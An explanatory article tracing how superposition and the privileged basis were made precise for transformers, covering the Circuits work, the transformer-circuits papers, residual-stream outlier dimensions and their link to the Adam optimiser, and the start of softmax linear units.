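# Superposition and the privileged basis: how the two ideas were made precise for transformers, 2021 to 2022

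## Neurons, features and the question that vision research left open

Superposition and the privileged basis are ideas from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine-learning research that studies the internal numbers of a trained neural network to work out what it computes. Superposition means that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, using directions that partly overlap. A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the network's design treats differently from other directions. Researchers studying image classifiers had a rough version of the superposition idea by 2020. Between December 2021 and September 2022, a group mostly at Anthropic, an AI company, extended both ideas to transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, and made them exact enough to test.

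### Vectors, directions and overlap

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights (numbers set during training) and passes on a new list. The list a layer produces for a given input is called an activation vector. If the layer outputs 512 numbers, each input becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space, and the basis is the set of 512 axes, one for each number.

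A direction in this space specifies the proportions in which to combine the coordinates. Each axis is a direction with all the weight on a single coordinate. The dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, measures how far an activation vector points along a direction of length 1. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, the activation vector (3, 4) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. This is the vector's whole length, so it lies exactly along the direction. The vector (4, −3) gives 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. It and the direction are orthogonal, so adding more of one to an activation vector doesn't change how far that vector points along the other. The vector (1, 0) gives 0.6, a partial overlap. Most of the argument about superposition concerns overlaps of this kind.

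A unit in a neural network also computes a dot product. It multiplies its incoming weights by the matching entries of the previous layer's activation vector, sums the results, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a nonlinear function. InceptionV1, the image classifier at the centre of the early work, uses ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. For example, a unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) and a bias of −0.7 outputs 4.3 for the input (3, 4). For (1, 0), the sum is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the output is zero. A unit with a ReLU can therefore respond to a strong overlap and ignore a weak one completely, which a purely linear unit cannot do.

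### Features and neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image or the fact that a text is in French. The exact definition is disputed, and it shifted even within one group of researchers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that introduced the group's programme for vision networks, defined a feature as any scalar function of the input, meaning any single number computed from it. It reserved "meaningful feature" for features that respond to a property someone could put into words. Two years later, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah found the broad definition unsatisfactory because under it any mixture of features is also a feature. A detector for "car and cat" would count, even though it seems arbitrary compared with a car detector, which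 seems to track something real about images.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make the same objection. They also don't restrict the word "feature" to concepts that people understand, since AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. They provisionally define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because a network large enough to settle a disagreement may not exist.

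"Toy Models of Superposition" is more definite about how networks represent features than about what a feature is. Each feature has a direction, and when several features are active, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. If features 1 and 2 have directions W₁ and W₂ and strengths x₁ and x₂, the vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. A feature's strength may depend on the pixels or words in a complicated way, but the step from strengths to vector has to be linear.

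"Neuron" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use and refers to one coordinate of a layer that has a privileged basis, for instance because a ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. A feature's direction need not lie along one of the coordinate axes, but when it does, a researcher can read the feature off a single neuron.

### What the vision work had concluded

*Zoom In*, an essay by researchers then at OpenAI, opened the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill. It presented three claims as speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits that people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. At the time, many researchers doubted even that single neurons detect what they appear to detect, and some held that image classifiers mostly pick up texture.

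The best-documented reply to the doubters was a family of curve detectors in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron in the family responds to curves with a radius of roughly 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence. They optimised images to make a neuron fire, which produced curves. They looked at the photographs that excited it most, tried synthetic curves, and rotated images until one detector stopped firing and the next one started. They identified a curve-detecting procedure in the incoming weights, found that later neurons using the detectors respond to circles, spirals and similar shapes, and finally set the weights by hand and got much the same behaviour. They conceded that some rare second stimulus might also activate these neurons. This is strong evidence about a handful of neurons. They based their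 wider judgement, that the typical neuron (or sometimes another direction) is understandable, on thousands of hours of looking and did not report a count.

Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to one. The usual example is unit 55 in InceptionV1's mixed4e layer, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) had already published pictures of this neuron in *Feature Visualization*, describing its subjects as cats, foxes and cars, and had concluded that neurons may be the wrong units for understanding networks. They had little to offer as an alternative. They found that random directions in activation space often look interpretable too, but less often than single neurons do.

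Olah and colleagues thought the cat-and-car neuron responds to cats and cars separately rather than to a shape they share, because images optimised to excite it contain recognisable eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, were more guarded about the same kind of neuron. They could not rule out a deep commonality between a paw and a car, but preferred to treat the two as unrelated features because that explanation was simpler.

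Polysemantic neurons are a practical obstacle for the Circuits method because it works by interpreting weights. A weight between a wheel detector and a car detector has an obvious meaning. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that can't be considered separately.

### Cars among the dog detectors

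*Zoom In* introduced superposition to explain such neurons, using one circuit as its example. In mixed4c, a layer somewhat past the middle of InceptionV1, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The weights to the next layer spread this car feature over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than passing it to another car neuron. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and suggested that it saves neurons for more important work. Later layers can still tell whether a car or a dog was present, provided that the two do not appear together. A footnote explained that superposition is possible because a space of n dimensions has room for exponentially many almost orthogonal vectors, though only n orthogonal ones.

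The circuit counts against the rival account that mixed neurons are unavoidable because detecting cars and detecting dogs are hopelessly entangled tasks. The network had a clean car neuron and mixed it with other features one layer later. The circuit does not establish that the later layer represents more features than it has neurons, since nobody had counted the features. Similarly, the footnote's point that almost-orthogonal directions are abundant does not establish whether training will find them, or how much error a network incurs by using them. *Zoom In* offered no equation for the trade-off between extra features and error, and no experiment in which superposition could have failed to appear.

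It also cites no sources for superposition, either in the main passage or in its footnote. Nearby passages do have citations, to *Feature Visualization* for the cat-and-car neuron and to 2016 work by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune for the term "multifaceted", which describes neurons that respond to several forms of the same thing. Olah and colleagues mention research on disentangled representations, which tries to separate the factors behind data, but don't name a paper. Their list of 44 references includes nothing on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a mostly-zero vector from a small number of measurements, or on sparse coding, which looks for an unknown set of directions whose sparse combinations make up the data. Both fields had studied closely related problems for years. In the acknowledgements, Olah and colleagues thank Bruno Olshausen, a neuroscientist well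 known for his work on sparse coding, along with many others, but don't say what he contributed.

By 2021, vision researchers had a well-supported claim about some neurons, a recognised problem with others, and a conjecture about the cause. Olah and colleagues hoped to solve the problem either by "unfolding" a network into one with pure features or by training networks in which mixed neurons never formed.

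### Why language models made the question pressing

A transformer language model takes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every possible next token. An embedding matrix E first turns each token into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum at each token position that every later layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers. Attention layers move information between positions. Each has parts called heads, and each head computes how much position i should draw on each earlier position j, then copies a linearly transformed version of the stream at j into the stream at i. MLP layers work on one position at a time. They multiply the stream by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate (usually GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU), multiply by a second matrix, and add the result to the stream. At the end, an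 unembedding matrix U turns the stream into scores for the next token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, began with models that had no MLP layers at all, and at most two attention layers. The reason this helps is algebraic. Write t_i for the token at position i, A_h(i, j) for the amount by which head h at position i draws on position j, and M_h for the matrix that the head applies to what it copies. Leaving aside biases and the rescaling step called LayerNorm, the scores that a one-layer model gives at position i are

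U E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i, j) · U M_h E t_j

The product U E is a table with one row and one column for every token, and its entries record how much each token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. U M_h E is a table of the same shape for tokens that the head attends to. The amounts A_h(i, j) come from applying a softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions, to scores from a third such table. Because the rows and columns of all three tables correspond to tokens, which people already understand, the tables can be read without knowing what any coordinate of the residual stream stands for.

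An MLP layer prevents this because its nonlinear function sits between the two matrices, so one cannot eliminate the activations between them by multiplying the matrices together. Olah compares weights to the instructions in a computer program and activations to its variables. The line y = x + 5, in his example, is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y are. An attention-only transformer is like a function that one can describe by its arguments and return value alone. Understanding a transformer with MLP layers requires identifying the variables, and those layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

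Elhage and colleagues saw reasons for optimism about interpreting MLP neurons. The activation function should encourage features to line up with neurons. An MLP layer also typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and information can bypass the layer entirely, so there should be less pressure to crowd features together. But they had far more trouble forming hypotheses about these neurons than about attention heads. The exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. In a comment added in February 2023, Olah called the lack of progress on MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness.

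That paper also uses the word "superposition" for the residual stream. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, 25 MLP layers have written to the stream, with 100 times as many neurons in total as the stream has dimensions, and the same number of neurons have yet to read from it. Elhage and colleagues inferred that the layers must somehow be communicating in superposition. The neuron count suggests this but doesn't establish it, because many neurons could be writing about the same few features. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues acknowledged in mid-2022 that interpretability researchers often treated superposition as the default explanation because it was more appealing than the alternatives, and that there was little evidence for it.

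The three main papers and their questions were:

- **22 December 2021**, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*: can one work out from its weights what a very small transformer computes, and which of its activations have a privileged basis?
- **27 June 2022**, *Softmax Linear Units*: can a different activation function make more MLP neurons interpretable without making the model worse?
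- **14 September 2022**, *Toy Models of Superposition*: do neural networks ever represent more features than they have dimensions, and if so, when?

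## Which coordinates of a transformer carry meaning: the privileged basis and its test

A researcher who reads an activation vector one number at a time needs some reason to think that the individual numbers stand for anything. A privileged basis provides such a reason. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues define an activation as having a privileged basis when some aspect of the architecture, such as a ReLU, encourages features to align with the coordinate axes. If nothing in the architecture does this, the axes are only a convention for writing the vector down, and it makes little sense to ask what coordinate 37 means.

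### Changing the basis without changing the output

The argument that some axes are arbitrary takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose a matrix A produces an activation vector h = Ax and a second matrix B reads it, so that the output is y = Bh. Choose any invertible matrix M. Replace A with MA, and B with BM⁻¹. The activation vector is now Mh, and all of its coordinates may have changed, but the output is

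BM⁻¹ · MAx = BAx = y

Both networks give the same output for every input, so their behaviour is no reason to prefer the coordinates of h to those of Mh. The 2021 paper makes this point about rotations. Elhage and colleagues extended it to any invertible matrix in *Softmax Linear Units*, using word embeddings as their example. To find a gender direction in a word embedding, one has to construct it, for instance by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman".

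Let h = (1, 0), and let M rotate vectors clockwise by 45 degrees, so that h becomes (0.71, −0.71). The next matrix includes the opposite rotation, which restores (1, 0). Between the two rotations, a feature that lay on the first axis is spread equally over both axes, but the later layers receive exactly what they would have received without the rotation.

With a ReLU between the two matrices, the rotation can change the next layer's input. Without the rotation, the ReLU leaves (1, 0) as it is. With it, the vector becomes (0.71, −0.71), the ReLU sets the −0.71 to zero, and the opposite rotation turns (0.71, 0) into (0.5, 0.5). An anticlockwise rotation doesn't change the result for (1, 0), because (0.71, 0.71) has no negative entries. But it turns (0, 1) into (−0.71, 0.71), which the ReLU changes to (0, 0.71), and the opposite rotation turns that into (0.5, 0.5). Neither rotation preserves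 the next layer's input for every vector, as a change of basis must.

One can still swap two neurons in a ReLU layer along with their weights, or double a neuron's input and halve its outgoing weights, without changing the function the layer computes. After either change, a feature that was aligned with a single neuron is still aligned with a single neuron.

### Sorting a transformer's activations

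The algebra extends to the residual stream because the stream is a sum. If we multiply the embedding matrix and every matrix that writes to the stream by M, the sum of the embedding x and the first layer's contribution a becomes Mx + Ma = M(x + a). We then fold M⁻¹ into every matrix that reads from the stream, which cancels M and recovers x + a.

Attention heads have similar freedom inside them. A head scores how much one position should draw on another by taking the dot product of a query vector from the first and a key vector from the second, and rotating both vectors leaves their dot product unchanged. The information that the head copies travels in value vectors, which pass only through linear maps on their way to the stream. Elhage and colleagues went through the parts of a transformer in this way and marked each as privileged or not. With the reasons added, their list comes to this:

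| Activation | Privileged basis? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens (a single 1 among zeros) | Yes | Each coordinate is one vocabulary item |
| Scores for the next token | Yes | Each coordinate is one vocabulary item |
| Attention patterns | Yes | Each coordinate is one position in the text |
| MLP activations | Yes | A nonlinear function acts on each coordinate |
| Token embeddings and residual stream | No | Layers read and write through linear maps |
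| Queries, keys and values | No | Only dot products and linear maps use them |
| Outputs of heads and MLP layers | No | They go straight into the residual stream |

LayerNorm complicates the entry for the residual stream. Each time a layer reads the stream, LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their spread, multiplies each coordinate by its own learned weight and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can merge the subtraction, the weights and the bias into the neighbouring matrices, which leaves only the division of the whole vector by a single number. That number depends on the vector's length, which a rotation preserves and most other invertible matrices do not. The exact symmetry with LayerNorm is therefore under rotation, and the more general version in *Softmax Linear Units* holds only when the operations around the stream are purely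 linear.

A privileged basis allows features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. Elhage and colleagues wrote that a coordinate-wise nonlinearity makes alignment plausible. Olah extended his comparison with computer programs to memory layout. Processors have instructions that act on whole bytes, so programs tend to keep one thing in one byte, although they could scatter its bits. This helps with reverse-engineering a program, because the first task is to divide the memory into variables, and a tidy layout shows where each one begins and ends. Olah argued that activation functions make single neurons similarly convenient places to keep a feature. Polysemantic neurons resemble a program with a strange memory layout, which is much harder to decipher, though not impossible.

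A coordinate can respond to several features either because the features don't line up with the axes or because there are more features than dimensions. Only the second case is superposition. Suppose a two-dimensional activation holds two features, one along (0.71, 0.71) and the other along (0.71, −0.71). Each coordinate responds to both features, but the features are orthogonal, so a 45-degree rotation would give each its own axis. If we add a third feature, no rotation can do this, because there are only two axes. The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so mixed coordinates are expected there with or without superposition and don't show how many features the stream holds. A mixed MLP neuron is better evidence of superposition, because the MLP's activation function encourages features to align with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such activation function, which is why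 Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to be stronger there.

### The residual stream as a channel with limited bandwidth

A transformer's layers have to share the dimensions of the residual stream, whatever basis is used. A small model has hundreds of these dimensions, and a large one can have tens of thousands. Elhage and colleagues describe them as something like memory or bandwidth, because a layer can send information to later layers only by adding it to the stream. An attention head often writes to just 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily use separate subspaces without interfering with each other. What a layer writes stays in the stream until another layer removes it by adding its negative.

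Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components clear information from the residual stream. Some MLP neurons have outgoing weights that point almost opposite to their incoming weights, so they detect an amount in some direction and then subtract from it. Some attention heads attend mainly to the current token and apply a matrix with large negative eigenvalues, which would also cancel what is already there. Elhage and colleagues were tentative about both, and noted that such components might delete information only under certain conditions, not as a general way to free up space.

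"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In wide models, the token embeddings and the unembedding matrix mostly occupied a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, leaving the rest free for other layers. The layers still seemed to need far more dimensions than the stream had, so the paper infers that they communicate in superposition. It introduces the term "bottleneck activation" for a vector that sits between two larger ones. The residual stream is one, and so is a value vector, which is much smaller than the stream and carries everything that a head copies from one position to another. The paper predicts that both will be unusually hard to interpret.

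"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studies the connections between layers without interpreting the residual stream. If W_out writes a layer's output to the stream and W_in reads it into a later layer, the product W_in W_out describes the direct connection between the two layers. The paper calls these products virtual weights. Changing the stream's basis with an invertible matrix M turns the product into W_in M⁻¹ · M W_out, which equals W_in W_out. A researcher can therefore ask how strongly an early neuron drives a later one without deciding what any coordinate of the stream means. The answer is useful only if both neurons are interpretable.

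### Coordinates that stand out anyway

Some coordinates of a trained model's residual stream look different from the others, contrary to what the argument so far would suggest if taken as a prediction. *BERT Busters* (2021), a study of BERT and similar language models, appeared seven months before the other 2021 paper and reported a small number of "outlier dimensions" in the outputs of transformer layers. Disabling them changed less than 0.0001% of a model's parameters but seriously disrupted its performance. The effect appeared in six models of the BERT family and, with varying strength, in four others, including GPT-2. It emerged early in training.

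*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) disabled one dimension in the basic version of BERT by setting only 24 numbers to zero, the LayerNorm weight and bias for that coordinate in each of 12 layers. It counted a dimension as an outlier only if its parameters were unusually large across layers and disabling it did at least five times as much damage on a test of textual reasoning, so a large effect on performance is partly built into the definition. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites a high correlation between the size of these coordinates in a token's vector and how often the token occurred in training. If that correlation holds, at least some of these coordinates carry information about the input.

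Interpretability researchers took up the problem after Tim Dettmers and colleagues published work on "emergent outliers" in 2022. Dettmers's group found that large transformers have residual-stream coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate's. They were studying quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Four bits allow 16 levels. If one coordinate reaches 20 and most are near 1, levels spaced evenly from −20 to 20 are about 2.7 apart, and rounding loses most of the detail in the vector. Much of the later evidence on privileged bases comes from engineers who needed to know where the outliers came from to fix this.

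Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, separated the question of what the outliers represent from the question of why they lie along coordinate axes. They investigated the second and left the first open. If a model's choice of basis were arbitrary, a large feature would spread over all d coordinates and contribute around 1/√d of its size to each, or about 1/36 in the model they studied, where d is 1,280. The large values were instead concentrated in a few coordinates, which meant that something in the model or its training was breaking the symmetry.

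### The 2023 experiments

They trained a 200-million-parameter transformer and first looked for outliers, defined simply as values with a magnitude above 6. Over a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded this threshold at least once, with more in later layers than in earlier ones.

Because any such threshold is arbitrary, they also used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. Coordinates drawn from a Gaussian (the bell curve) have a kurtosis of 3. If half the coordinates are 1 and half are −1, the kurtosis is 1. If only one coordinate out of 1,280 is non-zero, it is about 1,278.

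If the axes have no special meaning, the coordinates of a single activation vector should have a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a Gaussian. In that case, each feature's direction should look random. A standard way to pick a random direction in many dimensions is to draw each coordinate independently from a Gaussian and rescale the result to length 1. An activation vector is a sum of several such directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, and a sum of independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian. Elhage and colleagues averaged the kurtosis over many tokens to get a reliable estimate.

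A kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out, because it could also arise in a privileged basis if the features themselves had Gaussian strengths. The researchers thought this unlikely, since many features seem to be sparse. Kurtosis also measures only the sizes of coordinates, so a high value shows that the axes are special but not whether any of them corresponds to a recognisable property of the text.

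The kurtosis of the trained model's activations was far above 3, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation. The rotation kept all the information in the vectors and removed only their relation to the axes, so it is a good check on the measure.

LayerNorm was the obvious suspect, as the one operation in the forward pass that treats coordinates individually. They replaced it with a version that does not subtract the mean and has a single learned scale α for the whole vector:

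xᵢ → α · xᵢ / √((1/d) Σⱼ xⱼ²)

This operation gives the same result in any rotated basis. The new model performed as well as the original, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

The other possible cause was rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding a very small number to a very large one loses part of the small one. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that models therefore benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues took a trained model that used the modified normalisation and multiplied every matrix that touches the stream by a random rotation or its inverse. In exact arithmetic, the rotated model computes the same function as the original. In practice, its loss rose very slightly from about 3.02 nats (the unit of prediction error), by much less than the difference between two training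 runs with different random seeds.

Rounding could still matter during training, when gradients can differ in size by many orders of magnitude. To test this, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations. In the first, every layer read from the stream through one shared rotation and wrote to it through the inverse, so all the layers computed in one basis and communicated in another. In the second, every read and every write had its own rotation, so no two layers worked in the same basis. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original. If precision depended on separating large and small features by coordinate, working in many unrelated bases should have raised the loss.

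In both models the stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. In the model with a shared rotation, though, the activations still had heavy tails after the rotation, in the basis where the layers compute. With independent rotations, the tails there were small and mostly confined to early layers. The outliers therefore appeared in the basis in which the layers' weights are stored, and they grew large only when all the layers shared that basis.

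### How an optimiser can favour an axis

Elhage and colleagues then pointed to Adam, the algorithm that had trained the models. An optimiser decides how to change each weight, given the gradient g, which records how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights by −ηg, where η is the learning rate. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight:

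m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, m, and of its squared gradient, v. After correcting both averages for their bias toward zero in the first few steps, it changes the weight by −η · m/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam does the squaring and division separately for each weight, so the result depends on the axes in which the weights are written.

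On Adam's first step, bias correction makes m equal the gradient g and v equal g², so each coordinate moves by the same amount. For a gradient of (0.8, 0.6), the step is (1, 1), ignoring the learning rate and the minus sign. If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (0.14, 0.99), Adam again takes a step of (1, 1), but in the original coordinates this is (1.41, 0), 45 degrees away from the step without the rotation. SGD would move along (0.8, 0.6) in both cases.

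The 2021 change-of-basis argument covers only the architecture, but Adam's updates also depend on the choice of axes. For a trained model to have no special residual-stream axes except by chance, the architecture, the distribution of the starting weights and the training rule must all be unaffected by rotation. A trained model and any rotated copy of it are then equally likely outcomes.

Elhage and colleagues presented the Adam optimizer as the most likely remaining cause, but said they could not rule out another mechanism. They had settled on Adam by eliminating other explanations and had not trained a model with a different optimizer.

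### Models trained without Adam

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, made the direct comparison by training versions of GPT-2 with about 130 million parameters using several optimisers. They designed one of these, OrthoAdam, for the purpose. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random rotation, does Adam's averaging and division in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the resulting step back. This keeps Adam's adaptive step sizes but no longer ties them to the model's own axes.

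All the models in the upper part of this table used a normalisation with one scale for the whole vector and a modified attention softmax that lets a head attend to nothing. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Training setup | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (per-weight division, no averaged gradient) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
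| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam, a separate scale for each coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam, LayerNorm | 188.4 | 26.6 |

The comparison between Adam and OrthoAdam is the most informative, because the two differ only in the basis where the division happens and reach nearly the same perplexity. It is strong evidence that Adam's per-coordinate scaling causes outliers. The same change also reduced outliers in larger models. With OrthoAdam and the modified softmax, a 1.4-billion-parameter version had a kurtosis of 3.0 on tokens after the first, compared with 351.9 under standard training.

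The last three rows show that Adam isn't the only cause. Giving each coordinate its own scale brought the outliers back, which makes sense because it reintroduces an operation tied to the axes. The result for ordinary softmax is harder to explain. Attention applies softmax across positions in the text, not across residual-stream coordinates, so it's hard to see how it could favour one axis over another. Kaul and colleagues' main results suggest that its effect is mainly on the first token. With OrthoAdam and ordinary softmax, kurtosis fell from 141.5 to 20.2 on tokens after the first, but only from 514.9 to 446.4 on the first token. Heads tend to attend to the first token when attending to other tokens wouldn't be useful, and it has the most extreme values. The outliers seem to include at least two phenomena, and changing the optimiser mainly reduces the one that affects every position.

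*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) proposed a mechanism for Adam's part in these extreme tokens. The gradient that enlarges the first token's vector shrinks during training. SGD's steps shrink with it, but Adam divides by the gradient's recent size, so its steps stay about the same length. The paper reproduced the resulting steady growth in a simulation with a single variable, and reported that switching to SGD and replacing softmax with ReLU in attention eliminated the peaks in small transformers. This explains how a value can become very large, but not why it lies on an axis.

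Normalisation also affects the size of outliers, even in forms that treat all axes alike. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, trained 130-million-parameter models with several kinds of normalisation, using AdamW, a variant of Adam. With every kind, kurtosis peaked at more than 10,000 times its starting value. It was highest with the version that has no learned weights, which works the same way under any rotation. When they removed the standard normalisation layers and made other changes to keep training stable, kurtosis was up to four orders of magnitude lower, with a maximum of about 20 on a measure whose minimum is 1. These models were also trained with AdamW, so its bias towards the axes does not always produce extreme outliers.

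He and colleagues' analysis helps to separate these causes. Let X be a table of activations with n inputs as rows and d coordinates as columns, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

n²d · Kurt(X) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (XᵀX)ᵢⱼ² = Σₐ,ᵦ (XXᵀ)ₐᵦ²

The right side depends only on dot products between inputs, so a rotation doesn't change it. It is large when the network represents different inputs similarly. The left side splits the same total between kurtosis and correlations among coordinates, and a rotation can shift some of it from one to the other. For example, if two inputs both have the activation vector (1.41, 0), kurtosis on this measure is 2, the kurtosis term is 16 and the correlation term is zero. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees to (1, 1) lowers kurtosis to 1 and makes each term 8. Architectural choices that make inputs look alike raise the total, and the optimiser influences how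 much of it is concentrated on single axes.

*Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) uses this identity to argue that Adam pushes the total into the kurtosis term, whereas SOAP, an optimiser that rescales gradients in a rotated basis, spreads it across coordinates. The paper's evidence comes from image-compression networks. He and colleagues had already found a similar benefit from SOAP in language models. When they cut a 125-million-parameter model to 8-bit precision, perplexity rose from 16.00 to 63.4 with the standard design and Adam, but only from 14.71 to 14.87 with SOAP and their modified architecture.

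Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They used Muon, an optimiser that treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. The gradient G can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain orthogonal directions and Σ contains the amounts of stretching between them. Muon discards Σ and steps along UVᵀ. Rotating G to RG changes the step to RUVᵀ, so the update rotates with the weights, as it does under SGD.

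Replacing Adam with Muon reduced the outliers but did not eliminate them. Park and colleagues report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, so a Gaussian scores 0. Among 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, the one trained with Adam scored 1,818.56. The common arrangement of Muon for most weights and Adam for the token embeddings scored 1,575.12, and using Muon for the embeddings too lowered the score to 361.35. The score fell to 0.04 when they kept Adam for the embeddings but made two further changes. They gave the normalisation a single scale, and they added a learned matrix after the embeddings and another before the unembedding, to spread any outliers over many coordinates. With only one of these changes, the score was 67 or 703, depending on which. The final model averaged 41.4 over ten benchmarks, compared with 41.5 for the Adam model. Outliers also did not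 appear when they trained a model with the full recipe on a trillion tokens.

This result fits the three conditions well, since changing the optimiser for most of the weights had little effect while other parts of the model still favoured the axes. It also limits what one can conclude about softmax from Kaul and colleagues' table, because Park and colleagues' model still had heads that concentrated on particular tokens, but without the extreme activations.

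The BERT experiments, in which disabling a few outlier coordinates ruined the model, don't contradict this, because a network that has trained with outliers may depend on them even if another network, trained differently, does just as well without any. *S2D* (2026) reviews several of these studies and concludes that the extreme sizes are preventable artefacts of AdamW. The evidence supports that for language models of up to about a billion parameters, where researchers have trained comparable models both ways. Kaul and colleagues go further and suggest that the outlier coordinates correspond to no meaningful feature, because the same ones are large whatever the input. This is harder to reconcile with the reported link to token frequency, since a coordinate that is large on every input can still vary in a way that carries information.

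### Special directions that are not axes

Some directions in the residual stream are special even though the stream is symmetric under rotation. Rotating vectors preserves their lengths and the angles between them, so any structure defined by them survives. For example, moving along the unembedding matrix's row for the token "Paris" raises the score of "Paris", and if the stream rotates, this row rotates with it. The small subspace that token embeddings mostly occupy also rotates with the stream. Rotation preserves the tendency, described in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, for the residual-stream vectors of random pairs of tokens to point in similar directions.

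*S2D* uses the decomposition UΣVᵀ to separate the directions in a weight matrix from their strengths. It argues that the dominant directions in U and V encode meaningful representations, while the extreme values in Σ are mostly by-products of optimisation. Rotating the stream turns U into RU and leaves Σ unchanged, so these directions can matter a great deal without lining up with any coordinate. A search for unusual coordinates would miss them.

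The change-of-basis argument implies that rotating the residual stream consistently leaves a transformer's output unchanged, which the 2023 experiments confirmed to within a tiny error. It also predicts that a trained model's features will have no special alignment with the stored axes, provided nothing in the architecture or training favours those axes. This prediction fails for ordinary models because Adam, and often the normalisation, favour them. Even where the axes do stand out, researchers cannot use kurtosis to determine what they represent.

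The argument is less informative for MLP activations. It explains why neurons there are reasonable candidates for features, but how many of them correspond to a single feature has to be measured, as earlier comparisons of neurons with random directions in vision networks had already shown. In June 2022, Elhage and colleagues then tried to increase that number by changing the activation function.

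## An activation function meant to make neurons cleaner: softmax linear units

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues tried to train models with less superposition, which they thought would be easier than untangling the features afterwards. They pointed out that people who want to reverse-engineer a network can also design it, choosing parts that make the job easier. They changed the activation function in the MLP layers, the component that gives those layers a privileged basis.

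### Replacing a sigmoid with a softmax

Many transformers use GeLU, which is close to

GeLU(x) ≈ x · sigmoid(1.7x)

The sigmoid acts as a gate with a value between 0 and 1. It is almost 1 for large positive inputs, which pass through nearly unchanged, and almost 0 for large negative ones. The formula is sigmoid(z) = exp(z) / (exp(z) + 1). Because 1 equals exp(0), this is the weight a softmax gives z when the only other score is a fixed 0, so each neuron's gate depends on that neuron alone.

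A softmax linear unit, or SoLU, drops the factor of 1.7 and replaces the fixed 0 with the scores of all the other neurons in the layer:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

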